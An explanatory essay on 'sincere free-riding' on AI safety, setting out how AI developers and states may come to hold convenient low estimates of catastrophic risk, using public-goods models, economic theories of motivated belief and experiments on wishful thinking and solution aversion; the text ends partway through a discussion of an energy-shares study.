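# Motivated Beliefs and Strategic Ignorance as Routes to Sincere Free-Riding on AI Safety

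## What is sincere free-riding on AI safety?

Sincere free-riding on AI safety occurs when a company or government leaves the burden of preventing an AI catastrophe to others because its leaders believe the danger is small, and they believe this partly because acting would require sacrifices. These leaders honestly report what they believe.

The concern is mainly with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and with the states that host them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree about how large the risk is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that 77% of the AI experts it surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people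 generally overstate those risks, so some must have held both views. When informed people disagree this much, a developer or state can settle on a low estimate of the risk without looking foolish or dishonest.

### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good when everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, as with street lighting and national defence. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good because a developer that makes its models safer also protects its rivals, their customers and people who have never used AI, and cannot exclude any of them.

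Public goods create a temptation to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to bear the burden of providing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which this temptation arises: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member would probably give up more by contributing than that contribution would bring back to them; and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The first two conditions fit AI well, but the third is shakier because a handful of frontier developers watch one another closely.

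Contributing to AI safety requires both spending resources and holding back. Testing takes computing power and staff time that could have gone into a better product. Some people in the field call this burden the "alignment tax", alignment being the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Holding back is the larger sacrifice. A developer that delays a release for further tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and governments face a similar choice between safety measures and the speed of their domestic industry, especially if they think other countries are taking no comparable measures. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. The obstacle,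 according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that a firm may expect its competitors to carry on at full speed while it holds back.

None of this is controversial among people who write about AI races. The papers on these races reviewed in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts too little investment in safety even when all parties recognise the collective benefit. Sincere free-riding differs because one of the parties no longer recognises that benefit.

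### A worked example

Suppose five equal actors would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Each can make a contribution to safety that costs 10 and cuts the risk by a tenth of its starting level, so contributions from all five would halve it.

If the risk is *p*, one contribution lowers it by 0.1 × *p*, which saves the contributor 0.1 × *p* × 1,000, or 100*p*, in expected losses. That exceeds the cost of 10 when *p* is above 10%. The same contribution saves the five actors 500*p* in total, which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 2%. Below 2%, a contribution costs more than it saves the group. Above 10%, each actor will contribute out of self-interest. Free-riding ordinarily happens between 2% and 10%, where each contribution benefits the group but loses money for the actor who makes it.

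Now take an actor whose evidence supports a risk of 15%, and let its belief slide.

| Risk the actor believes in | Value of one contribution to the actor | Value to all five | How a payment of 10 looks to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 75 | Worth making alone |
| 5% | 5 | 25 | Good for the group, a loss for the actor |
| 1% | 1 | 5 | A waste for everyone |

Once the actor puts the risk at 5%, it stops paying. If the risk is really 15%, it saves 10 but gives up protection worth 15 to itself and 60 in total to the other four actors. It would still join an agreement that bound all five, because it would pay 10 and expect its own loss to fall by 25. At 1% it would refuse even that, since halving a 1% risk is worth only 5 to it. The second drop in its estimate therefore does more damage than the first, because it removes the usual remedy for free-riding, a deal in which everybody pays.

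The example counts only the losses of the five actors, but many of the harms from AI would fall on third parties. If outsiders stood to lose another 45,000, a contribution would be worthwhile for the world at any risk above 0.2%. An actor that believed the risk was 1% and cared about outsiders would then have a reason to contribute.

Fudenberg and Koh derive three zones from a more demanding model, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Running ahead of that knowledge exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone) is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is for both to hold back. In between, either outcome is possible because each firm responds to what the other does, so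 the firms may cooperate and are not bound to shirk. Both firms in the model know the risk. If they instead underestimated it by enough, they could race in conditions where they would otherwise have held back.

In some races, the size of the potential disaster doesn't affect the decision to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players competing for a prize *V* that goes entirely to whoever deploys first, at a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. The leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. Both include the same expected loss, so leading beats following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Players in this model therefore don't need a comforting belief about the scale of the disaster in order to race. This result assumes that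 waiting doesn't change the odds of catastrophe, because the rival will deploy anyway and is just as likely to fail. In the five-actor example, however, each payment lowers the risk. The more an actor's own care can change the odds, the more its beliefs about the danger matter.

### Four actors who decline to pay

A second relevant body of economic research concerns motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because the beliefs are pleasant or useful, beyond what the evidence supports. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes people as trading accuracy against desirability, usually without noticing. Some people arrive at a motivated belief by receiving bad news and failing to take it in. Others practise strategic ignorance, also known as wilful ignorance, by avoiding available information because knowing it would hurt them or oblige them to act. For example, many people at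 risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, decline a free, accurate test. Similarly, an AI developer that never tests for a dangerous ability can truthfully say that it has seen no sign of it.

With this in hand it is possible to separate four actors who all keep their 10. The figures continue the example above.

| Actor | Evidence supports | Actor believes | Actor says |
|---|---|---|---|
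| Ordinary free-rider | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Strategic optimist | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Honest optimist | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sincere free-rider | 15% | 1% | 1% |

The ordinary free-rider knows that the group would gain from a contribution but prefers that somebody else make it. The strategic optimist also knows that the group would gain but hides it. The honest optimist is not free-riding, because on the evidence no contribution is worth making.

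The sincere free-rider differs from the honest optimist only in the origin of its belief. If the contribution had cost nothing, the honest optimist would still have put the risk at 1%, but the sincere free-rider would have put it nearer 15%. Real cases will come in degrees. An actor whose estimate fell from 15% only as far as 5% has a motivated belief but is also, judged by its own belief, an ordinary free-rider. Economic models of belief choice offer reasons why an actor would talk itself out of a payment that serves its own interest, as the sincere free-rider in the table does. One is that dread is unpleasant to live with long before anything happens.

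Writers on AI have sometimes conflated these types. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists conflict of interest among the causes of doubt about AI risk and compares the industry with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better", which is strategic optimism. The next paragraph cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Sinclair's man does not understand the point, so he belongs in the last row of the table. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) distinguishes two of the cases. It describes a classic free-rider problem among self-interested firms and, separately, a hypothetical idealistic founder who believes they have solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI, dismisses the few outside warnings and releases the system. Whether this founder is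 an honest optimist or a sincere free-rider depends on what the evidence supported and how the belief came about, which the paper does not specify.

The same test applies to the belief that the danger is great. A researcher whose funding or standing depends on that belief may come to put the risk at 15% when the evidence supports 1%. If all five actors acted on that estimate, they would spend 50 to avoid expected losses of 25.

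### Does free-riding require intent?

"Free-rider" sounds like an accusation, and many people would reserve it for someone who knowingly dodges a fare. They would say that a passenger who thinks the bus is free has made a mistake, and that sincere free-riding is therefore a contradiction in terms.

The reply is that the bus company loses the same fare either way, and that if the passenger avoided looking at the notice because of what it might say, the fare motivated the behaviour in both cases. In the five-actor example, the other four are worse off by 60 whether the actor that refuses to contribute is cynical or sincere, and the same 10 tempts both. The philosophical literature gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the free-rider problem by the incentive not to contribute, and allows that it can arise among people who would gain from contributing but hold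 false beliefs or interpret correct information irrationally. Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) argues that failing to pay for a shared good can be unfair even if the person never voluntarily accepted the good.

*Fairness, self-deception and political obligation* (Renzo, 2013) comes closest to the present case, though it is about what citizens owe the state. Some citizens say they owe nothing for the state's benefits because they do not want them. Renzo argues that this excuses them only if they would still reject the benefits had the wish to free-ride not biased their beliefs. Since self-deception is common and hard for others to detect, those who reject the benefits should have to give adequate reasons, and others may treat them as obliged if they cannot. Applied to AI, the argument would require a developer that says a precaution is unnecessary to justify that claim, and no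 one would have to prove bad faith.

The reply works better for predicting behaviour and designing rules than for assigning blame. On the usual account, free-riding is unfair because the free-rider claims a privilege while relying on others not to claim it, but an actor that sincerely puts the risk at 1% does not think it is relying on anybody. If it is at fault, that is probably because of tests it did not run or warnings it did not read before it reached that estimate. In a stricter sense of the term, if none of the five contributes, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because nobody is producing anything the others could benefit from.

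### Why the difference matters

Three of the four actors in the table say "1%", and outsiders mostly have only those statements to go on, because developers hold a good deal of information about their own systems that regulators and independent researchers lack. Disclosure can still expose a strategic optimist, since some memo or former employee has the 6% figure, and a court or newspaper can compare it with the public statement. It can't expose a sincere free-rider, whose internal memos also give 1% and whose staff testify to that figure in good faith. Penalties for deception don't apply, because nobody has deceived anyone.

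A binding agreement suits ordinary free-riders, who already accept that the group would gain, but a sincere free-rider who puts the risk at 1% sees no gain to share. New evidence should change an honest optimist's mind. Motivated beliefs, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, resist many forms of evidence but respond to what people gain or lose by holding them. Making safety cheaper, or making people lose more when they are wrong, might therefore change a sincere free-rider's mind when another report would not. Researchers can also use this responsiveness to tell the types apart.

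### How much of this has anyone tested in AI?

The idea of sincere free-riding on AI safety combines the economics of public goods with the study of motivated belief. Each has a large literature, but few studies examine whether a stake in AI changes what a person believes about its dangers. Most work on AI races takes beliefs as given.

Some research comes close to documenting sincere free-riding. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), found that developers were less motivated to address risks that competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to fall outside their responsibility. This is evidence about motivation rather than belief, since developers may neglect a risk even when they judge its size correctly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) deals directly with belief. A safety case is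 a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and the paper warns that developers who write one for their own system engage in motivated reasoning. For instance, they might test a model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it. The paper bases this warning on general psychology, not on measurements of developers.

Most experiments on AI races don't study how people come to judge a shared risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and each unsafe choice raised the chooser's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe option, and neither did their appetite for risk. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling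 behind. Because the experimenters set the risk, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, the result is more informative about how people act under a given risk than about how they come to judge a shared one.

Evidence also suggests that much optimism about AI has ordinary reasons behind it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a long-running technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed over forecasts and over what would cause what, but seldom over present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the current state of the technology and both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast new abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. *Why They Disagree*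 makes no claim about why anyone argued as they did. However, present evidence constrains forecasts less than it constrains claims about current facts, so convenient beliefs would have more room in disputes about forecasts.

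## How can someone come to believe what suits them?

In standard economic models, people care about outcomes such as money and health, and their beliefs matter only as a guide to action. To explain motivated belief, economists add belief-based utility, the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from what later happens. Matthew Rabin replaces U(c) with U(c, p), where c is what happens to a person and p is what the person believes (*Belief-Based Utility*, lecture slides for the Russell Sage Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics, 2016). For example, someone who thinks they have just eaten poisoned food is distressed right away, even if the food was fine.

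Anticipatory utility is the kind of belief-based utility that comes from looking forward to the future or dreading it. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, sets out a simple version for a person at risk of Huntington's disease. If p is the chance of being healthy, the person's welfare is

f(p) + p × u(healthy) + (1 − p) × u(ill)

where f(p) is the comfort of expecting good health. There is no cure, so if the person had nothing else to decide, they would do best to believe that they were certainly healthy. Their comfort would rise, and the other two terms, which depend on the real chance, would not move. Once they have decisions to make, such as whether to have children or when to retire, the false belief can lead them to choose badly.

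George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this trade-off in 1982. According to *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), workers in the model have accurate beliefs when they choose an industry, and they understand that they will later play down the hazards of their work and perhaps not invest in safety equipment. A summary by FEE, a free-market foundation, adds that higher wages attract them to the hazardous jobs.

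In a simplified example, a worker has a 10% chance of an injury that would cost 1,000. While no safety equipment exists, believing that the chance is 3% does no harm and reduces the expected loss the worker dreads from 100 to 30. Then equipment that removes the danger goes on sale for 60. It is worth 100, but the worker values it at 30, declines to buy it, and so misses a net gain of 40. The order of events matters because, if the equipment had been on sale from the start, buying it would have ended both the danger and the fear, and the worker would have had no reason to deny the risk.

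The evidence on real workers is mixed. Econlib describes a study of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, against 100% in the most hazardous ones, such as logging. The workers in hazardous industries did not deny the danger, though they may still have underrated it. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?*, review studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of their routine tasks. That fits Akerlof and Dickens, but people can also stop noticing a familiar danger through habituation, without any wish to feel safe.

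### Why a little optimism is cheap

Brunnermeier and Parker turn the trade-off into a general theory of belief. In their two-period version, a person's well-being is

W = ½ × (the payoff the person expects) + ½ × (the payoff the person gets on average)

The first half of W uses the person's own beliefs, and the second half uses the true probabilities. The "optimal" belief is the one that maximizes W. Optimism raises the first half directly but lowers the second half only by leading to worse decisions.

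Small biases do very little of that damage. A person with accurate beliefs picks the best action, and a small bias shifts the choice only slightly, to an action that is nearly as good. Halving a small bias halves the comfort but cuts the damage to about a quarter. For this reason, Brunnermeier and Parker find that some optimism is typically better than none, and that people should be more realistic when mistakes would do more harm.

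The theory can predict pessimism about the world as well as optimism, because which belief is comfortable depends on what a person has at stake. In one example, identical investors can bet for or against an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of them put that chance at 82% and buy, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against the asset, so nobody believes the true figure. Pessimism is comfortable for investors who have bet on a fall, and alarm can be comfortable in the same way for a researcher whose standing depends on it.

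### Beliefs that give permission

A developer that feared a catastrophe would find a low estimate of the risk soothing even if precautions were free, so dread alone does not make its belief depend on what safety costs. *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) models a different motive that does create this dependence, the wish to be allowed to do something profitable.

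Rabin compares two people considering an activity that is worth v to them and has probability q of doing harm of size 1 to others. One weighs the harm against the benefit and gets v − q from going ahead. The other follows a rule of going ahead only if q is no higher than some threshold y, and gets the full v from doing so. If y equals v, the two act identically whenever they hold the same belief about q.

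The person who weighs harms and the rule-follower differ in what they want to find out. Let v and y both be 0.3, let q be 0.2, and suppose a free test would settle whether the activity is harmful. The person who weighs harms gets 0.1 without the test. With it, they go ahead in the 80% of cases where the activity is harmless, which is worth 0.24, so they take the test. The rule-follower already gets the full 0.3 and would get only 0.24 with the test, so they refuse it. If q were 0.4, the rule would forbid the activity and the rule-follower would want the same test. With the threshold held fixed, the gain from not looking grows with v, so a permissive belief is worth more to someone who would otherwise have to give up more.

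Rabin's rule-follower reads evidence correctly and is biased only in choosing which evidence to gather. The result also depends on the rule-follower feeling no obligation to investigate as carefully as a disinterested person would. With that obligation, the two would behave alike.

In AI, the dread motive applies to what a developer or state could itself lose, while the permission motive applies to harm to outsiders. Outsiders bear most of the potential loss in the extended version of the five-actor example.

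### How a warning disappears

Wishing to believe something is not enough to produce the belief. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, which builds on a model they published in 2002, people also attend to and recall news selectively. A person receives news in the first period, acts and lives with their expectations in the second, and experiences the outcome in the third. Someone who receives bad news can record it as bad (realism) or can misread it, explain it away or forget it (denial). Bénabou and Tirole allow for a practical motive as well as comfort, since confidence helps people persevere with long projects they would otherwise abandon.

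People who know they forget bad news should doubt their memory when they recall none. Suppose an actor has an even chance of receiving a warning about AI. The evidence supports a risk of 15% with a warning and 1% without one. The actor forgets half the warnings it receives, so when it remembers no warning, there is a one-in-three chance that it received one. An actor unaware of this habit will put the risk at 1%. An actor that knows its habit will put it at about 5.7% (a third of 15% plus two-thirds of 1%). Both figures are below the 10% at which one of the five actors would pay for safety out of self-interest, so even the self-aware actor fails to pay after forgetting a warning.

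But Bénabou and Tirole find that a self-aware actor gains no comfort on average when comfort rises in step with belief. The actor is too calm after a lost warning and too anxious when there was none, so its belief averages 8%, the same as an honest actor's. The gains and losses in comfort cancel out, and only the bad decisions remain. Denial that brings lasting comfort therefore seems to require some blindness to one's own habits.

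Someone who comes to believe what suits them also needs an argument for it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach the conclusion only if they can. David Messick and Keith Sentis, whom Rabin quotes, suspected that in simple decisions people quickly know what they want and put most of their mental effort into finding principles that support it. The economic model in *Wishful Thinking* includes a similar limit, since a belief is harder to hold the more easily the evidence would show it to be false. Experts are so divided over AI risk that a developer that wants a low estimate can find a respectable argument for one.

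### Why public goods invite denial

In all these models, a convenient belief brings comfort or permission but can also lead to wrong decisions. With a public good such as AI safety, other people bear most of the harm from those decisions.

In the five-actor example, each actor would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and a payment of 10 cuts the risk by a tenth. Let the true risk be 15%, and suppose the other four pay nothing. Following Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, let s be the weight an actor gives to dread, so that its total burden is

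payment + expected loss + s × dreaded loss

A realist pays 10, which lowers the risk to 13.5%, so its burden is 10 + 135 + 135s. An actor in denial believes the risk is 5% and pays nothing, so its burden is 150 + 50s. Denial adds 5 to the actor's combined spending and expected losses but removes 85 of dreaded loss, so it lightens the burden whenever s is above 5/85, or about 0.06. The two-period model of Brunnermeier and Parker in effect sets s at 1, because it gives expectations the same weight as results. At that weight, denial leaves the actor 80 better off, at the expense of the other four.

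The result changes if a single payment does more to reduce the danger.

| Share of the risk that one payment removes | Cost of denial to the actor | Dreaded loss that denial removes | Denial pays when s is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 85 | above 0.06 |
| 30% | 35 | 55 | above 0.64 |
| 50% | 65 | 25 | above 2.6 |
| 100% | 140 | −50 | never |

In the last row, the realist gives up 10 and has nothing left to dread, so denial would bring no benefit. An actor in this position is like a householder who can cheaply and completely fix a leaking gas pipe. When the issue is a public good, actors are near the top of the table. Their own contributions barely change the outcome, so a mistaken belief does them little harm and realism gives them little relief.

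Economists usually make this argument about voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can hold mistaken political opinions with almost no personal consequences. Bénabou and Tirole warn that the personal stakes may be higher than they look, since people also value their convictions for what holding them shows others and themselves. The argument applies even less well to frontier AI developers, because there are only a few and a leading one may control a sizeable share of the risk. It fits a small state or a single employee better, and it fits best in a race like Tan's, where players race whatever they believe about the size of the disaster. Those players lose nothing by holding a comforting belief, so they may well acquire one.

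However, people can also deny a risk when being wrong would harm them greatly. Schilbach reports on a study by Emily Oster and colleagues (2013) that followed people at risk of Huntington's disease for ten years. Fewer than 10% took the predictive test. Untested people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90% made much the same choices about pregnancy and money as people who knew they would not get the disease. Such mistakes mainly harm the person and their family. But, as in the top row of the table, nothing these people could do would remove what they dreaded.

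The calculation also predicts implausibly extreme beliefs. If dread matters at all, an actor that has stopped paying should come to believe that the risk is zero, since this does it no further harm and removes another 50 of dreaded loss. Rabin's slides for the Russell Sage Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics raise a deeper problem, which is that people free to believe anything would choose beliefs that both comforted them and led them to act well. For example, one of the five actors could believe that its own payment removed the whole danger. It would then pay 10, dread nothing and face a true expected loss of 135, for a total burden of 145, which would be lower than that of any actor in denial.

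Motivated optimism could therefore lead a developer to overrate its own safety work. The developer would contribute to safety but see no need for outside checks or further precautions. Whether a developer underrates the danger or overrates its safety work probably depends on which belief is easier to defend, and the models do not settle that.

### Can anyone choose a belief?

People cannot simply decide what to believe. An offer of money, for example, cannot make someone think that it is raining. None of the models assumes otherwise. Rabin's rule-follower chooses which tests to take, and the forgetful actor loses the memory of a warning. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the distortion as hard-wired and subconscious. They suggest that people start out too hopeful and become less so by thinking harder when more is at stake. Their example is an academic who assumes that a paper will be easy to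 write and has doubts only when asked to commit to presenting it next week. People have some control over how carefully they check their beliefs, and they can stop checking once they have an answer they like.

*Optimal Expectations* still assumes that the mind in some way registers the harm of being wrong. *Priors and Desires* proposes a simpler process, in which beliefs shift automatically towards whatever would make the chosen option turn out well. An optimist who decides to have a picnic becomes more confident of good weather than if they had decided to stay at home. On this account, deciding to build AI would make a company more optimistic about it.

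The difference between these accounts matters for public goods. If beliefs follow payoffs automatically, a developer whose conduct decides the outcome could be as biased as one whose conduct barely affects it. The bias would still exist, but the table above would be much less convincing.

*Rational Irrationality* reports that some economists doubt anyone can know whether people have preferences about their own beliefs. Turning down free information would reveal such preferences. Schilbach explains that a person who cared only about outcomes would never turn it down when no one else's reaction was at stake, because they could always ignore it. A person who does turn it down must expect the knowledge itself to hurt.

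### When dread leads to action

Dread might also push people towards safety. For a realist in the five-actor example, a payment of 10 saves 15 in expected losses and another 15s in dread, where s is the weight the actor gives dread. When the true risk is 6%, an actor without dread free-rides because the payment saves it only 6, but one that gives dread a weight above 0.67 finds the payment worthwhile and contributes.

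There is some evidence that people act to escape dread. In a study by George Loewenstein (1987), summarised by Schilbach, students asked about imaginary experiences preferred a painful electric shock now to one in a year or in ten years, apparently to get it over with. But taking the shock at once leaves nothing to fear, whereas one of the five actors that pays its 10 still faces nine-tenths of the danger. When the risk is 15%, paying removes 15 of dreaded loss, while coming to believe the risk is only 5% removes 100. An anxious actor that can find a respectable argument for 5% therefore gets far more relief from accepting it than from paying.

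The result changes if the actor's decision determines whether the others act. Suppose all five would halve the risk together, but only if this actor signs the agreement. Signing costs it 10 and cuts its expected loss by 75. As before, an actor that puts the risk at 5% will sign, but one that puts it at 1% will refuse. Lowering its estimate from 5% to 1% therefore leaves the actor 65 worse off in payments and expected losses and spares it only 15 more of dreaded loss, which is worthwhile only if s is above 4.3. An actor that expected to cast the deciding signature would thus have good reason to keep its estimate high enough to sign. However, an actor may settle on its estimate years before anyone drafts an agreement, like the worker who decided that the job was safe before the equipment came on sale.

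## How strong is the evidence that interests bend beliefs?

People often believe what benefits them, but this does not show that the benefit shaped the belief. An engineer at an AI company who thinks AI is safe may have joined because they already thought so. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random. If two groups see the same evidence and differ only in what they stand to gain, a systematic difference in their beliefs must come from the stake.

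### Stakes handed out at random

In *Wishful Thinking*, Guy Mayraz assigned 145 Oxford students to be either "farmers", who earned more if the price of wheat ended high, or "bakers", who earned more if it ended low. Everyone studied the same charts of past prices and predicted a later price, with a bonus for accuracy. The roles gave no information about wheat prices, and the predictions could not affect the price. Cautious students had a reason to lean the other way, since a farmer who predicted a low price would at least collect the bonus if the price fell. Farmers still predicted higher prices than bakers, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. The gap was wider on charts that left the students less certain.

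The result has not held up well. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), by Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found apparent pessimism when they tried to replicate it in 2022. Engelmann's team noticed that field studies of wishful thinking mostly concern things people fear, such as illness, while laboratory studies had mostly offered prizes, so they ran experiments in which participants had something to dread.

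In each trial, a pattern flashed on a screen, and participants earned money for identifying which of two types it was. One type carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock (or, in later experiments, a loss of money) within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect whether the shock came. Across five experiments with 1,714 people, participants were worse at recognising the threatening pattern than the other one. The fifth experiment presented the same kind of payoff as a loss to some people and as a gain to others. The bias appeared only for losses, while people facing gains leaned towards pessimism.

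These findings support the dread motive better than a general tendency to believe whatever benefits us. But a shock that arrives within eight seconds is very different from a catastrophe that may be years away, and misreading a pattern is easier than talking oneself out of believing a report.

Both studies also bear on whether people become more realistic when mistakes cost them more. The argument that public goods invite denial depends on this being true. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory implies that a fivefold increase in the accuracy bonus should cut the bias to a fifth, but when Mayraz raised the top bonus from £1 to £5, the gap between farmers and bakers did not shrink. Engelmann and colleagues varied their bonus by factors of up to 200. In their first three experiments, people took longer and reported concentrating harder with higher bonuses, but they were no more accurate and no less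 biased. In the fourth, people could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and a higher bonus reduced the bias among those who used the chance to look harder.

Money therefore seems to reduce this bias by getting people to gather better evidence. It does little when the evidence gets no clearer. In a study by Simmons and Massey (2012), for example, football fans stayed too optimistic about their own team even when an accurate forecast could earn them $50.

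### Excuses for keeping the money

A separate group of experiments supports the permission motive, the wish to feel entitled to do something profitable. In *Conveniently Upset*, Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2015) paired each "allocator" with a partner who could accept a bribe that shrank the pair's joint earnings. Some allocators could take many of the partner's tokens and others only a few. This limit had no bearing on the partner's honesty, but allocators who could take more did take more, and were more likely to think the partner had accepted the bribe. They apparently found it easier to take from someone they believed to be corrupt.

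Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010) studied a situation closer to an AI developer's, because their participants had to judge an unclear risk to somebody else. Participants chose between a fair split of money and a split that favoured themselves and left the other person with a lottery ticket. They picked the selfish split more often when the odds of the lottery were unknown than when they were known to be 50%. The difference disappeared when participants first had to judge unknown odds in choices that gave them no incentive to be optimistic, because once they had committed to a view of ambiguity, they could not easily adopt a more optimistic one.

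In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Christine Exley found that people treated the risk that a donation would come to nothing much like a risk to their own money, as long as they did not have to choose between keeping money and giving it. When they did have to choose, the same risk deterred them far more. Participants gave the risk more weight when it excused them from giving, even though they knew the exact odds and had not misjudged them. Similarly, an AI developer could accept a 5% estimate of catastrophe and still decide that a safety measure is not worth paying for because its benefits are uncertain. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a motivated belief about the danger.

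### News about oneself

A developer's test results are also evidence of how competent its staff are, and people respond differently to news about their own competence than to other news. Bénabou describes two studies, by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, in which participants repeatedly received accurate information about how their IQ ranked against others'. In both, they responded less to bad news than to good. The asymmetry vanished when the rank was a random number unrelated to the person.

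Florian Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tracked how the effect of such news changed over time. Right after learning their results on an IQ test, people adjusted their beliefs to good and bad feedback alike. A month later, the good feedback still influenced their beliefs, but the effect of the bad feedback had largely faded, and those who had received it remembered it less well. Paying people to remember accurately reduced the difference. This is the best experimental support for Bénabou and Tirole's account of forgotten warnings, although the feedback concerned intelligence and nobody else's safety depended on it.

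Other researchers have looked for the same asymmetry and not found it. Alexander Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared news about ability, news about money and news that was neither good nor bad for the participant. People departed from the ideal in much the same way in all three cases, so the departures could not be due to wanting a particular answer. Kai Barron (2021) found no asymmetry when people learned about their chances of winning money. Follow-up studies on news about the self have given mixed results, according to a review by Drobner (2022) that Engelmann and colleagues cite.

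Part of the disagreement is statistical. The ideal in these studies is Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after new evidence, given what they believed before. Suppose one reader puts the chance that an AI system is dangerous at 30% and another puts it at 2%. Both then read a test result that is three times as likely if the system is dangerous. Under the rule, the first reader should move to 56% and the second to about 6%. The second reader may seem to be in denial after moving only 4 points, but has made no error.

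Critics have used reasoning of this kind against a well-known finding by Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) that people discount bad news about future life events. A sceptic may also have honest grounds to distrust a report that contradicts much of what they know. The experiments with random stakes therefore deserve more weight than those that compare people who already disagreed, since the farmers and bakers, for example, had no reason to start with different views about wheat.

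### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

If the price of a contribution in the five-actor example rose from 10 to 40, the risk above which an actor would pay alone would rise from 10% to 40%. The actor would have a good reason to contribute less readily, but it should not change its estimate of the risk, because it would have learned nothing new about it. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) use that term for people lowering their estimate of a problem because they dislike the remedy. This is the closest match in the experimental literature to an AI developer that doubts the danger because safety would be expensive.

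In the best-known of Campbell and Kay's four studies, American participants read a scientific estimate of future warming and a policy for dealing with it. Some read about taxes and government regulation, and others read about new technology promoted through the free market. IFLScience reported that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expected, compared with 55% of those who read about the market. The policy made no such difference among Democrats, who had less reason to object to either one.

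The fourth study used crime to test whether people on the left would react the same way to a remedy they objected to. Supporters of gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. In Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Troy Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

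The difference of 33 percentage points is large, and participants' earlier opinions cannot explain it because they were randomly assigned a remedy to read about. But there are possible explanations other than motivated belief. Participants were not paid for accuracy, so some Republicans may have rejected the warming estimate to express opposition to the tax. Readers who distrust advocates of regulation might also discount a forecast that comes with a call for regulation, even if they have no wish for the climate to be stable. An AI company could similarly discount warnings of catastrophe from people who also ask for a pause.

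Evidence from outside the original experiments is suggestive. During the Covid-19 pandemic, conservative Americans gave lower estimates of the death toll after watching a video about government regulation than after one about market solutions, but only in one of the two scenarios researchers tested. According to PsyPost, Erin Hennes and colleagues found that people who worry about the economy and strongly support free markets tend to be more sceptical about climate change and to perceive the same information about it differently. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, and more strongly among Republicans than Democrats. They point out that this correlation could arise because doubt about climate change weakens support for the policy or because dislike of the policy weakens belief in climate change.

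The evidence so far concerns remedies that offend people's values, but an AI developer is more likely to object that a remedy would cost it money. *Seeing Green* (Hanlon, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a financial stake directly in a trial with 3,806 American adults. Some received a portfolio of energy shares, usually worth $50 or $100, to follow and trade for six weeks. The portfolios started with either fossil-fuel or renewable-energy companies, chosen at random. If people bend their beliefs to fit their holdings, those given fossil-fuel shares should have become less supportive of action on climate change.

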